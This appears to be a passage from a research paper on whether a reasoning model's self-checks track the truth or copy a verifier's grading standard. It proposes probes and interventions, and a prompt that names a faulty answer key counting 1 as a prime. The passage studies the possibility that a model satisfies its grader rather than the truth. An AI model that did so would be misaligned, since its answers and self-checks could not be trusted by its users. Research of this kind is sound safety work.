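The first two patterns favour the view that the model copies the verifier's standard, while the last favours the view that it tracks whether the answer is true. To test this further, researchers could train one probe to predict whether an answer is true and another to predict whether the verifier accepts it, using questions on which the two differ. They could then separately alter the signal that each probe detects. If the model stops writing "wait" when they alter the acceptance signal but not when they alter the truth signal, its check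 follows the verifier. The opposite result would show that its check follows the truth.

The prompt could also name the marker, for example by stating that the answer will be marked against an old textbook that counts 1 as a prime. Then 5 is a sensible answer under any interpretation of the model's check, so the trace matters more. A model that tracks primes could write that there are four but that the textbook's answer is five. If the check copies verdicts, the model's count itself should change with the marker named.

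In some tasks, such as Countdown and SAT, a model can test its answer against the question, and existing results suggest that its checks track correctness rather than copy the verifier. Copying is more plausible for verdicts trained by RISE, which rewards the model for matching the verifier's score. Neither set of results shows whether the standard is the model's own, because in both cases the model applies a standard it was given.

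Evidence that the model owns the standard would have to come from conflicts over it. An experimenter could tell the model, without giving a reason, that the answer key gives 5, and see whether it recounts, questions the key and traces the disagreement to counting 1 as a prime. A model that owns the standard should resist a false definition but give way to a good argument, such as a mathematical context in which a different convention is useful. It should also apply its conclusion later in the conversation without a reminder. If it argues that 1 is not a prime and then approves a list containing 1 in its next check, the argument is no evidence that it holds the standard as its own.
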